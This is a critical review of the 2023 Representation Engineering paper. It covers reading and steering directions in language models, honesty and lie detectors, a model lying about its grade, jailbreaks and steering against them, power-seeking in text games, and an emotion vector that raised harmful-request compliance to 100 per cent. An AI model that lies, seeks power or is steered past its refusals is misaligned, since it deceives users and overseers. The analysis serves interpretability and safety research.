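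On TruthfulQA with the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy from reading the last token fell from 53.9 to 37.9 per cent, a larger proportional loss than when the researchers asked the model directly. Accuracy from reading the middle piece of the word "truthfulness" fell only from 52.4 to 51.8 per cent. No token was best in every case. On school science questions with the largest model, accuracy fell more when reading the end of "truthfulness" than when reading the last token.

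### Why the signs alternate

For each pair, LAT subtracts one activation from the other and scales the difference to length one. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences and takes the first component as the reading vector $v$.

PCA begins by subtracting the mean of its inputs, because it looks for variation around the mean. With concept prompts this does little harm. The pairs are random, so about half the differences point towards more of the concept and half towards less, and the mean is close to zero. With function prompts, the researcher always subtracts the reference activation from the experimental one. Every difference then points roughly the same way, and the mean is the very thing the researcher wants to find. To stop PCA from discarding it, Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference:

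$$(-1)^i\left(A_f^{+(i)} - A_f^{-(i)}\right)$$

Here $A_f^{+(i)}$ and $A_f^{-(i)}$ are the activations of pair $i$ under the experimental and reference prompts. Suppose there are four differences, and the first number in each reflects honesty while the second reflects something incidental.

| | Differences | Mean | After subtracting the mean | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
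| Every second one reversed | (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 0), (−3, 0), (3, 0), (−3, 0) | (1, 0) |

Without the reversal, PCA returns the incidental direction instead of the honesty direction. The reversals here happen to match the pattern in the second number and so remove its variation, but the method works without this match. If the differences came in the order (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, −1), the reversed set would have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the first component would still be (1, 0).

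Bolukbasi and colleagues had solved the same problem in 2016 by subtracting each pair's midpoint, which gives PCA every difference in both directions. *EasySteer* (2025) presents a software framework for steering that includes both this version and one that applies PCA to the plain differences.

Leaving out the reversal may explain some poor results for the method. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the 2023 recipe as PCA on plain differences. They point out that if all the differences were equal, PCA would find no variation and could not return a direction. But if every second difference were reversed, PCA would recover the right direction exactly in that case. Im and Li then steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering with a difference of means reached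 90 per cent accuracy, while steering with PCA reached 64 per cent. In their plot for another behaviour, the desired and undesired answers differed along a direction almost at right angles to the PCA vector, as in the first row of the table. If their code followed their formula, they did not test the recipe that Zou and colleagues described.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so someone has to decide which end means "honest". Zou and colleagues used labelled examples to decide this and to choose the layer, so LAT still needed some labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) had the same limitation. Because LAT's score is a dot product with a fixed direction, critics soon objected that it was a linear probe under a new name.

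### Reading truthfulness

The main test of reading used MC1, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score. The standard procedure ranks the answers by the probability the model assigns to their text. Zou and colleagues added a stronger baseline that prompts the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and averages the steps, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

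They extracted the LAT direction from three sources: 50 school science questions, five examples written by the 13-billion-parameter model, and TruthfulQA's six sample questions, each with a false answer added. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model size (billions) | Probability of the text | Model's own rating | LAT, science questions | LAT, model's examples | LAT, sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
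| 7 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| 13 | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| 70 | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

LAT beat the model's own rating by a large margin for the smallest model and by 7 to 11 points for the largest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it led by four points at best, and the direction from the science questions did slightly worse than the rating. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points for that direction. Zou and colleagues explained elsewhere in the paper that a small sample of texts sometimes shares a superficial feature, which PCA then picks up.

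The researchers concluded that the low standard scores arise largely because the models knowingly give answers that depart from their internal concept of truth, which they called dishonesty. The scores support the weaker claim that the models hold more information about the right answers than the standard procedure reveals. But that procedure measures how probable an answer's wording is, which also depends on its length and on how often people write such things. A model can assign a high probability to a myth without asserting it. The largest model's score nearly doubled when the researchers asked it for a rating instead. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection also applies, since an accurate direction may not represent the model's own belief.

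Zou and colleagues tested LAT on five standard question sets against few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, and gave both methods the same number of examples. Averaged over the three sizes of LLaMA-2, LAT scored 10.8 points higher than few-shot prompting on two of the sets but only 0.8 points higher on CommonsenseQA. On CommonsenseQA, LAT scored lower than few-shot prompting when both used the largest model.

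They also compared LAT with CCS on DeBERTa, one of the models from Burns and colleagues' study. Over six datasets, LAT averaged 82 per cent accuracy and CCS 69. The gap was widest on COPA, where the task is to pick the more plausible cause or effect of an event (90 against 61), and narrowest on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question (70 against 68).

However, Zou and colleagues took the CCS scores from the earlier paper. They did not rerun CCS with the prompts they had written for each dataset, or on the token they read, which was the word for the concept. In Burns and colleagues' test on DeBERTa, where both methods used the same prompts, PCA had done almost as well as CCS. The 13-point lead therefore probably comes from the prompts and the choice of token, and is weak evidence that PCA is better than the CCS loss.

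### Reading vectors, contrast vectors and LoRRA

Zou and colleagues tried three ways of controlling a model's behaviour. The simplest adds the same reading vector from LAT to the activations for every input.

A contrast vector depends on the input. While the model answers a question, the researcher runs the same question through it with two opposing prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". The difference between the two sets of activations is the vector for that question. Activation addition instead computes its vector once and reuses it across inputs.

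Editing an early layer changes what later layers compute, so contrast vectors computed in advance for those later layers no longer fit. Zou and colleagues therefore edited the earliest layer first, recomputed the vector for the next layer before editing it, and so on. Contrast vectors need more than three times the usual computation.

Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) avoids that overhead by training the effect into the model. It adds small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to the attention weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix has a million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it is the product of a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix, which together have 16,000.

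Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model towards particular answers. LoRRA trains it towards particular activations. For an ordinary instruction and reply $x$, the frozen original model $M$ supplies a target at each chosen layer $l$:

$$r_l^t = R(M, l, x) + \alpha v_l^c + \beta v_l^r$$

$R(M, l, x)$ is the original model's activation, $v_l^c$ is the contrast vector for this example, $v_l^r$ is an optional reading vector, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their strengths. If the original activation is (1.0, 2.0), the truthful prompt gives (1.2, 2.1) and the untruthful prompt gives (1.0, 2.3), then the contrast vector is (0.2, −0.2). With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0$, the target is (2.0, 1.0). Training adjusts the adapters to bring the adapted model's own activation, $r_l^p$, close to the target:

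$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \left\| m\,(r_l^p - r_l^t) \right\|_2$$

The mask $m$ is zero for tokens before the reply, so only the reply's tokens contribute to the loss. The adapted model sees the plain instruction without either prompt, so it learns to behave as if someone had shifted its activations. After training, the adapters can be merged into the weights, where they add no computation.

For honesty, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0$, so the reading vector from LAT had no effect. They trained for 40 to 80 steps with 16 examples per step, or at most 1,280 examples.

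### Pushing harder in the direction an activation already leans

A vector still needs an operation to apply it. Two of the three that Zou and colleagues describe, adding the vector and projecting it out, were already familiar from word embeddings. The third, which they call piece-wise, looks at the activation's score and adds or subtracts the vector accordingly:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{sign}(h \cdot v)\, v$$

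With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation (3, 1) scores 2.6, so the operation adds $v$ and gives (3.6, 1.8). The activation (−3, 1) scores −1.0, so the operation subtracts $v$ and gives (−3.6, 0.2). Both scores move further from zero.

Zou and colleagues used this operation to make a chat model, Vicuna-13B, refuse harmful requests. They first found a direction for harmfulness from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They then added a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The direction still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90 per cent accuracy, even though the model obeyed both. The piece-wise operation strengthens the model's existing classification of a request, whereas adding the vector would shift every request towards being classified as harmful.

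The test used 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful instructions the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones it carried out.

| Attack | No control | Adding the vector | Piece-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 / 94 | 99 / 86 | 99 / 88 |
| Handwritten jailbreak | 65 / 98 | 78 / 95 | 84 / 96 |
| Automatically generated jailbreak | 16 / 98 | 81 / 92 | 83 / 92 |

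Both kinds of control helped greatly against the automatically generated jailbreak, and the piece-wise operation did only slightly better than plain addition. Both also made the model carry out fewer harmless requests when there was no attack. The researchers did not report testing an attack designed to get past the control.

### Control on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues used the same TruthfulQA multiple-choice score to compare their three kinds of control with a variant of activation addition. The variant takes the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token only, which they found worked better than the original. They made the reading vectors and trained LoRRA on the Alpaca collection of general instructions, to avoid leaking information about the test questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

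| Method | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition (variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

Zou and colleagues reported the contrast vector's gain of 18.1 points in the larger model at the front of the paper and claimed a new best result on the benchmark. The reading vector, which comes directly from LAT, gained much less and was the weakest of their three methods. The two stronger methods took their direction from a pair of prompts applied to each input. LoRRA kept about two thirds of the contrast vector's gain and adds no computation once trained.

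This is the paper's best-measured result on control, but it covers only how the model ranks given answers. Zou and colleagues did not score the truth and informativeness of answers written with the contrast vector applied, although Li and colleagues had done so for their own method. They did check LoRRA's effect on other abilities, and the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three standard question sets rose during training.

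The comparison lacks several baselines. LoRRA is a form of fine-tuning, so the obvious baseline is the same adapters trained in the ordinary way on truthful answers, but the table omits this. It also omits inference-time intervention. Zou and colleagues state that asking the model directly to be truthful did not help, but they give no figures.

Later comparisons suggest that the missing baseline could have scored either higher or lower than activation editing. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning low-rank adapters for faithfulness left LLaMA-2-7B's score on this measure about the same, while editing activations improved it more. But *LoFiT* (2024) reports that a trained method did much better than zero-shot prompting, inference-time intervention and representation engineering on Gemma-7B and two LLaMA-2 models, with at most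 500 training examples per dataset. For TruthfulQA, the method was trained by preference optimisation on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. That comparison applied representation engineering at only one layer, whereas the 2023 contrast vectors edited many, so it does not show how well the strongest 2023 method would have done.

### The honesty detector

Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which states what it believes even if it is mistaken. To detect dishonesty, they used the function version of LAT with the honest and dishonest personas and true sentences.

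The resulting vector distinguished held-out examples of the two instructions with more than 90 per cent accuracy. This is the only success rate the paper reports for detecting honesty with the vector, and the task was fairly easy. The sentences were the same under both instructions, so the vector had to detect which persona the prompt had assigned. This is quite different from detecting when a model decides to lie, because the model playing a liar was repeating a true sentence.

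They then built a detector that gives each token a dishonesty score by adding up the vector's scores over 20 middle layers and reversing the sign. They ran it on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored in situations that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one, a student with a D− has secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model first said D−. When asked what it would do if it needed to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the detector gave higher dishonesty scores.

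For its first answer, the model assigned D a probability of 39.8 per cent, C 37.3 per cent, and A and B about 11 per cent each. It wrote D only because it was set to pick the most probable token. If it had sampled from these probabilities, it would have claimed a better grade about six times in ten. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that honesty can be a matter of degree, which a single reply may hide.

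They also reported that the lie detector responded to deliberate lies, but also to invented facts, misleading statements, and phrases in which the model only discussed lying, such as "say that I did better". A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a sentence where the model refused to use the gun on children. They conceded that the lie detector might not reliably track intent, and left a full evaluation of lie detection to future work. They gave no false-alarm rate with these examples, so the examples don't show how the detector would perform in use.

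In an appendix, Zou and colleagues wrote that their work helps researchers make progress on deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals until it has enough power to pursue its own. The experiments didn't test for this kind of deception, because the models were either playing an assigned role or facing a small temptation in an invented story.

There is even less evidence that steering with the honesty vector works. In one example from Zou and colleagues, a model correctly names Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but says the highest mountain is in the United States when they subtract the vector. In another, a model that has been prompted to lie answers truthfully when they add the vector. They report success in all cases but do not say how many cases they tested.

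### Five directions for utility

Utility, in this paper, means how good a situation is for the person in it. The ETHICS dataset contains pairs of short scenarios in which one is better than the other, and Zou and colleagues used them to compare five ways of finding a direction in the 13-billion-parameter model:

- the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate"
- PCA on unlabelled scenarios
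- K-means, an algorithm that sorts unlabelled points into groups, with the direction running between the centres of two groups
- the difference between the means of the better and the worse scenarios
- the weights of a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, trained on the labels

They had adapted four kinds of test from neuroscience, and they used three of them on each direction. First, they measured how accurately the direction picked the better scenario. Second, they cut off 250 scenarios in the middle and had the model continue each one twice for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They then used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. Third, they projected the direction out and measured how far accuracy fell.

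Logistic regression picked the better scenario most accurately, but adding or removing its direction had little or no effect on the model. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction predicted the better scenario well and steered the model well, but removing it barely lowered accuracy, so the model must also have encoded the information elsewhere. PCA and K-means had strong effects in all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall.

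Li and colleagues had found the same gap between reading and steering for truthfulness in LLaMA-7B. The gap reappeared with a different concept, model and measure, which makes it one of the more dependable findings of 2023.

Their own default method, PCA, did not win this comparison, and later researchers have mostly moved to the difference of means. Im and Li give a mathematical reason. Among all constant vectors $v$, the average difference minimises

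$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$$

where $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations for the desired and undesired answers in a pair. The formula measures distance between activations, so it cannot guarantee better behaviour, but in their experiments the difference of means also steered better. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established method for building steering vectors, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the PCA recipe alongside its rivals before choosing the difference of means as simpler and well supported.

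Zou and colleagues also asked whether separate concepts fit together. Risk is the expected size of a loss:

$$\text{Risk}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max(0, -U(s'))\big]$$

For a situation $s$ and an action $a$, the formula averages over possible outcomes $s'$, weighted by their probability, and counts only those with negative utility $U$. The researchers had another model write the five most plausible outcomes of each scenario, then used LAT directions for probability and utility to fill in the formula. The result rose with the score from a separate risk direction, most clearly in the earlier layers. They show this in a scatter plot but give no correlation coefficient. This hints that the directions are consistent with one another, but alarming words in a scenario might raise both quantities without the model calculating risk.

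### Power-seeking in text games

The most realistic test of control used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark by Pan and colleagues in which a model plays text-based games. The benchmark scores the reward the model earns, how much power it seeks and how immorally it behaves. Zou and colleagues trained LoRRA adapters with the Alpaca instructions and two prompts, one asking the model to play a power-seeking, immoral character and the other a power-averse, moral one. They then tested the adapted models on 30 games.

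| Model and control | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion, towards immorality and power | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7-billion, none | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7-billion, away from them | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13-billion, towards immorality and power | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13-billion, none | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13-billion, away from them | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

All the scores for power and immorality moved in the intended direction, and steering away from them did not meaningfully reduce the models' reward. The adapters were trained on ordinary instructions, so this is also a fair test of whether their effect carries over to a new setting. But the improvements are small, between 4 and 7 per cent, and steering the larger model towards power and immorality changed almost nothing. The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so some of the smaller differences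 could be noise. It also has no row for a model that was only prompted to play a moral character, which would show whether the training added anything beyond the prompt it was based on.

### Smaller experiments and demonstrations

Of the remaining experiments, the one on memorised text had the best controls. LLaMA-2-13B could finish 89.3 per cent of a set of famous quotations word for word. Zou and colleagues found a direction by comparing famous quotations with invented ones, and subtracting it cut the figure to 47.6 per cent. A direction from the opening lines of famous books cut it to 37.9 per cent. When they randomly shuffled the numbers in either vector, the model still completed at least 85 per cent of the quotations, so the effect depended on the direction. Accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent, so the vector did little harm to that kind of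 knowledge.

For emotion, the researchers had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios meant to provoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming the feeling. The activations in the later layers formed a separate cluster for each emotion. Adding the happiness vector raised the 13-billion-parameter chat model's compliance with 500 harmful requests from 0 to 100 per cent, while the sadness vector left it at 0. The compliance rate does not measure how useful the answers were, and the researchers did not test a random vector of the same length, which might also have made the model refuse less often.

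To test for social bias, Zou and colleagues asked the same model to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It described a black woman 60 per cent of the time, which does not match the real pattern of cases. Subtracting a bias vector cut this to 13 per cent and reduced mentions of women from 97 to 55 per cent. They had extracted the vector only from stereotypes about race, so they took its effect on gender as a sign that the model has one general representation of bias. The evidence for this general representation is weak because it comes from one disease and a few sample sentences.

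Zou and colleagues give only sample replies as evidence for fact editing. After they added a vector built from the contrast between sentences placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and sentences placing it in Paris, the model's replies placed the tower in Rome but kept the Louvre in Paris. This looks better than Turner and colleagues' attempt to move the tower. But a few chosen replies don't show how often the edit works or which other facts it disturbs, and Zou and colleagues did not compare it with existing methods that edit facts by changing a model's weights.

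## The argument from neuroscience

Researchers working on word embeddings and images had already used most of the operations in *Representation Engineering*, but Zou and colleagues had a broader aim, a "cognitive science of AI". They took their outlook from a dispute among neuroscientists about what it takes to explain thinking, relying on *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain*. In that paper, Barack and Krakauer (2021), a philosopher and a neuroscientist, set out both sides and argued for one.

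### Two views of the brain

The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing connections from neuron to neuron. Its supporters expect to explain thinking the same way. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s how a network of simple units could compute collectively. Its supporters describe the activity of a population of neurons at any moment as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron's firing rate, much as a network's activation is a point in activation space. They explain thinking as movement within such spaces or transformations between them.

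| | Sherringtonian | Hopfieldian |
|---|---|---|
| What computes | Nodes that transform signals and pass them on | Movement within or between representational spaces |
| What carries it out physically | Neurons, circuits and pathways | The combined activity of many neurons |
| What Zou and colleagues matched it to | Mechanistic interpretability | Representation engineering |

Barack and Krakauer illustrate the difference with an experiment in which a monkey watches a field of dots, some of them moving together, and moves its eyes to show the direction of that movement. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one visual area detect the motion and pass signals to neurons in a second area, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold and the eyes move. But many individual neurons in the second area don't add up the evidence. The running total appears only when researchers combine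 the neurons' activity, and Hopfieldians think this combined activity is what should be described.

Both sides accept that single neurons and populations matter, and Barack and Krakauer call the contrast between them "facile". The dispute is about which facts explain thinking directly and which only explain those facts. When a ball breaks a window, its speed and hardness explain the break, and its molecules explain the hardness. Hopfieldians think the wiring between neurons is like the molecules, and explains thinking only indirectly.

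Their best example of a Hopfieldian explanation comes from a memory experiment. Monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and later had to recognise or recall them while researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex. The neurons' collective activity varied in more independent ways, or dimensions, on correct trials than on incorrect ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the activity that depended on non-linear combinations of task conditions.

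A small example shows why extra dimensions would help. Suppose an animal must respond when exactly one of two signals, $x$ and $y$, is present. It should respond at (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not at (0, 0) or (1, 1), and no straight line separates the two groups. If the population also has a third number $z$ that equals 1 only when both signals are present, the score $x + y - 2z$ is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.

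The Hopfieldian view has its own difficulties. Some single neurons seem to carry clear information, such as the grid cells that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. The connections between brain regions are also very specific. Barack and Krakauer reply that both facts help explain the population's activity, which in turn explains thinking. They also concede that nobody has a theory of what operations movements in these spaces perform, and that older structures such as the spinal cord may suit Sherringtonian explanations better.

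Zou and colleagues wrote that the Hopfieldian view "has shown more promise" for higher-level cognition, but neuroscientists had not settled the matter at the time. In *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, Ebitz and Hayden describe population thinking as coming to rival the single-neuron tradition and say it has had its greatest impact so far on the study of movement. Barack and Krakauer themselves took part in *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a conference session organised by Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023).

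### What the 2023 paper borrowed

Zou and colleagues adopted the Hopfieldian unit of analysis, putting representations at the centre and setting aside the lower-level mechanisms that produce them. The abstract printed in the paper, in an early version and a later revision, contrasts "representations" with "neurons or circuits" and does not mention populations. Zou and colleagues mention populations of neurons in the introduction, when they describe the brain.

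Representation engineering is called "top-down" because it starts with a concept people already have, such as honesty, and looks for the network activity that goes with it. Bottom-up researchers start with the network's parts and work out what they do. A top-down search is faster when the concept is good, but it won't turn up a concept nobody thought to look for.

The research methods also came from biology. Zou and colleagues modelled linear artificial tomography on brain scanning and proposed four kinds of test for judging a direction.

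| Test | What the researcher does | Model in biology | What success would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept from activations, including on unfamiliar data | Neural correlates | The activations carry the information |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the activity and compares with a baseline | Stimulation | The activity affects behaviour |
| Termination | Removes the activity and measures the loss | Lesion studies | The activity is necessary |
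| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only the identified activity | Rescue experiments in genetics | The activity is sufficient |

This list is useful, and Zou and colleagues found the gap between reading and steering utility because they tested for more than correlation. However, they relied mainly on correlation and manipulation and did not apply the recovery test to the utility directions.

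Recovery is also harder to test in a network than the comparison with genetics suggests. A geneticist disables a gene, puts a working copy back and checks whether the lost function returns, which helps to rule out other damage as the cause. In a network, removing a direction and restoring the same amount of it always returns the original activation, so the model behaves as before whatever the direction means. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (3, 1) leaves (1.44, −1.08), and adding back 2.6 times the direction gives (3, 1) again. An informative test has to remove more than the direction under study, for example by blocking all the model's information about the concept and then restoring only that direction.

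Zou and colleagues borrowed less from Barack and Krakauer's definition of a representation. By that definition, a representation is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The system uses it to produce behaviour, and it can combine with other representations and occur without its usual cause. When a monkey sees a picture of an aeroplane, activity in its visual cortex reveals the picture's category. Barack and Krakauer would want to find the same activity when the aeroplane is absent, as when a person plans or remembers a flight.

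Manipulation and termination test whether the system uses the representation, and the experiment that computed risk from utility and probability was a first step toward testing combination. Zou and colleagues came closest to testing for activity without its usual cause in an experiment about dogs. They compared a model's activations with and without an added instruction about dogs, while it otherwise followed ordinary instructions. Adding or subtracting the resulting vector made the model write more or less about dogs in their sample replies. But the instruction about dogs was still in the prompt when they recorded the activations, so this was not quite the test that Barack and Krakauer had in mind. By Barack and Krakauer's standard, most of the 2023 directions count as information that a model holds and sometimes uses, and it remains open whether they are representations in the fuller sense.

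### Whether machine learning had "no analogue"

The Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning", according to Zou and colleagues. Taken literally, this is wrong. Hopfield's own work was on artificial networks, and Barack and Krakauer cite it as the illustration of how distributed networks compute. (Zou and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the view with Hopfield networks, which are one particular design.)

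Their review of earlier work also counts against the claim. They criticise methods that interpret one neuron at a time for ignoring that neural representations are distributed, and the sources they cite for this go back to 1984. They also list several studies that located concepts as directions in image networks. In 2016 White had used the same smile vector both to add smiles to images and to score images for smiling, and Kim and colleagues had tested whether a direction mattered to a classifier's answer.

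*Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), published in the same month as Barack and Krakauer's article, described one approach for studying both brains and artificial networks. Chung and Abbott looked at the shape formed by a population's varied responses, such as its responses to one object seen from many angles, and connected that shape to the task the network performs. This approach is very close to the analogue that was supposedly missing.

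In 2023, much of the work on the internals of language models was about circuits, and few researchers had tried to read and control a range of safety-related concepts with one set of methods. Zou and colleagues wrote that they were identifying an "emerging area", which implies that other people were already working in it. The comparison with neuroscience gave that area a common description, but machine learning already had this kind of analysis.

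### What deleting a layer shows

Zou and colleagues made a stronger argument against explaining networks by their circuits alone. They cited a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues, who found that image networks with residual connections still worked well after losing a layer, and later studies that reported similar behaviour in language models. Zou and colleagues called these findings "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition".

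Residual connections explain much of the robustness, because deleting a layer removes one contribution to the running vector and leaves the others in place. Suppose each of three layers adds a tenth of whatever it receives. An input of 1 becomes 1.331 after all three layers, or 1.21 if the middle one is deleted. Without residual connections, each layer would receive only the previous layer's output, so deleting one would break the only path through the network.

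A circuit can also have parallel routes. If two groups of components can each produce an answer, the network can still produce it without one of them, and a description of both groups and their connections explains why. The deletion studies are therefore evidence against the view that every layer performs one indispensable step, but researchers can study circuits without holding that view.

The same reasoning would count against representation engineering. If a behavior surviving a deletion showed that circuits were the wrong unit of explanation, the model's ability to judge utility without its "Love" minus "Hate" direction would show that directions were the wrong unit too. In both cases, the network more likely stores or computes the same thing in more than one place.

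Deletion studies do create a practical problem for research on circuits. If another component takes over when one is removed, the removed component looks less important than it normally is, and a researcher can miss it. Zou and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that finding circuits takes considerable manual effort.

### Where mechanistic interpretability fits

Zou and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability on the Sherringtonian side, but their own description of it fits awkwardly there. They describe circuits as connections "between individual neurons or features", and a feature can be a direction spread across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues had already explained in 2021 why the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, and Nanda and colleagues had steered an Othello network along directions found with probes.

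Barack and Krakauer's article gives two ways to decide whether research on circuits is Sherringtonian. First, Sherringtonians can accept that a group of neurons carries information jointly, as long as the explanation rests on the specific connections between the neurons. Research on circuits meets this condition. Second, they say Sherringtonians must assign meaning to individual neurons, which they consider a serious weakness because it would require a separate neuron for a thought such as "snow is white". Many researchers who study circuits instead look for meaning in directions, as Hopfieldians would expect, and explain behaviour by connections.

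Representation engineering is only partly Hopfieldian. Barack and Krakauer's examples are about how activity moves through a space and how many dimensions it uses, whereas the usual reading vector is one fixed direction. No single direction through the original two-dimensional space could solve the task in which an animal must respond only when exactly one of two signals is present. Zou and colleagues plotted how activations moved along two principal components as a model read good and bad scenarios, but only as an illustration. They acknowledged that they had mainly analysed subspaces, and left trajectories and curved surfaces to later research.

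### A scanner that records everything

The usual kind of brain scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity and blur together many neurons. A researcher with access to a language model can copy every number in it exactly, run the same text again and get essentially the same numbers, or change one number and see what happens. The model's wiring is also completely known. Neuroscientists study populations of neurons partly because nobody can trace all the connections in a human brain, and that reason doesn't apply to language models.

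The analogy still holds for experimental design. In both fields, researchers compare activity under two conditions that they hope differ only in the property of interest. If the conditions also differ in other ways, recording the activity exactly doesn't fix the comparison.

Inferring what activity represents is also as uncertain in networks as in brains. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) write that neuroscientists have found it "irresistible" to connect brain activity with what it represents, although such interpretations are difficult to establish. Barack and Krakauer warn that complex systems contain many accidental correlations, and that activity tracking something in the world may play no part in the computation. Language models at least make this easier to check, though a scan that only records activity makes little use of this advantage. Researchers can add or subtract a direction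 on thousands of inputs with little effort and compare the effects with those of random directions, which would be very hard to do in a human brain.

### More is different

The best argument for a top-down approach doesn't depend on neuroscience. Zou and colleagues appeal to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist P. W. Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that people could start from those laws and work out how complicated things behave. He argued that new regularities appear at each scale and that people have to study them there. Citing the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, Zou and colleagues add that researchers should choose units of analysis that reveal general rules about the phenomenon.

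A language model's weights and input determine its output probabilities, so in one sense anyone who has the weights has a complete explanation. But that explanation doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model claimed a B+ when it had received a D−. "It represented its answer as dishonest" would be a better explanation, if true, because it could also apply to thousands of other lies that involved quite different components. Barack and Krakauer make a similar point about brains, where researchers can sample different neurons from a population and still find the same path through the space. On this view, studying representations would be the right approach even for someone who had already traced every circuit.

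Anderson's argument shows that such units may exist, but not that "honesty", as captured by one vector, is one of them. That depends on whether the rule holds in new cases, and the 2023 results are mixed. The direction derived from a handful of true and false answers also worked on TruthfulQA, which supports a general unit. But the honesty detector responded when the model merely talked about lying, and the truth classifier that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt fell below chance on negated sentences, so whatever it had found was a poor unit for truth.

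When a general rule fails, people usually look to the level below for the reason. Engineers can treat temperature as a single quantity until a material behaves oddly, and then they need to know about its molecules. Barack and Krakauer likewise call lower-level explanations essential, and they want a theory of how the two kinds of system interact. Lower-level explanations matter for AI safety because a monitor is most needed in unfamiliar situations, where a rule learned from familiar ones is most likely to fail. Anderson's essay therefore supports studying representations alongside circuits, and gives no reason to expect either to be enough alone.

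### The Hopfieldian view of step-by-step reasoning

*Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same ideas to chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It describes a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" as a stimulus that moves the model between representation spaces.

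Their procedure was close to linear artificial tomography. They ran 128 questions with and without the phrase, subtracted the activations at the last token, and took the first principal component of the differences in each of the last five layers. They call the set of differences a "neural population", the neuroscientists' term for a group of cells, and the line through the principal component a "representation space". They left attractors, the stable states towards which a system's activity settles, to future work. Since attractors are central to Hopfield's idea, the paper mostly applies new names from neuroscience to a familiar method.

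Hu and colleagues used the directions in part to find reasoning errors. They scored each token by the dot product of its representation with the directions, averaged over the layers, and subtracted a threshold of 10. They counted a token as an error when its score fell below zero. In their worked case, the score dropped when LLaMA-2-7B confused hours and minutes in a sum. The example is promising, but they present it as a case study and don't report how often the method finds errors or raises false alarms.

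They also added the directions to the activations instead of using the phrase, choosing the sign as in Zou and colleagues' piece-wise operation. If the directions captured the phrase's effect on the model, adding them should produce similar gains. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent.

| Task | Question alone | "Step by step" prompt | Directions added |
|---|---|---|---|
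| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.3 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| School mathematics (SVAMP) | 80.7 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| StrategyQA | 65.1 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
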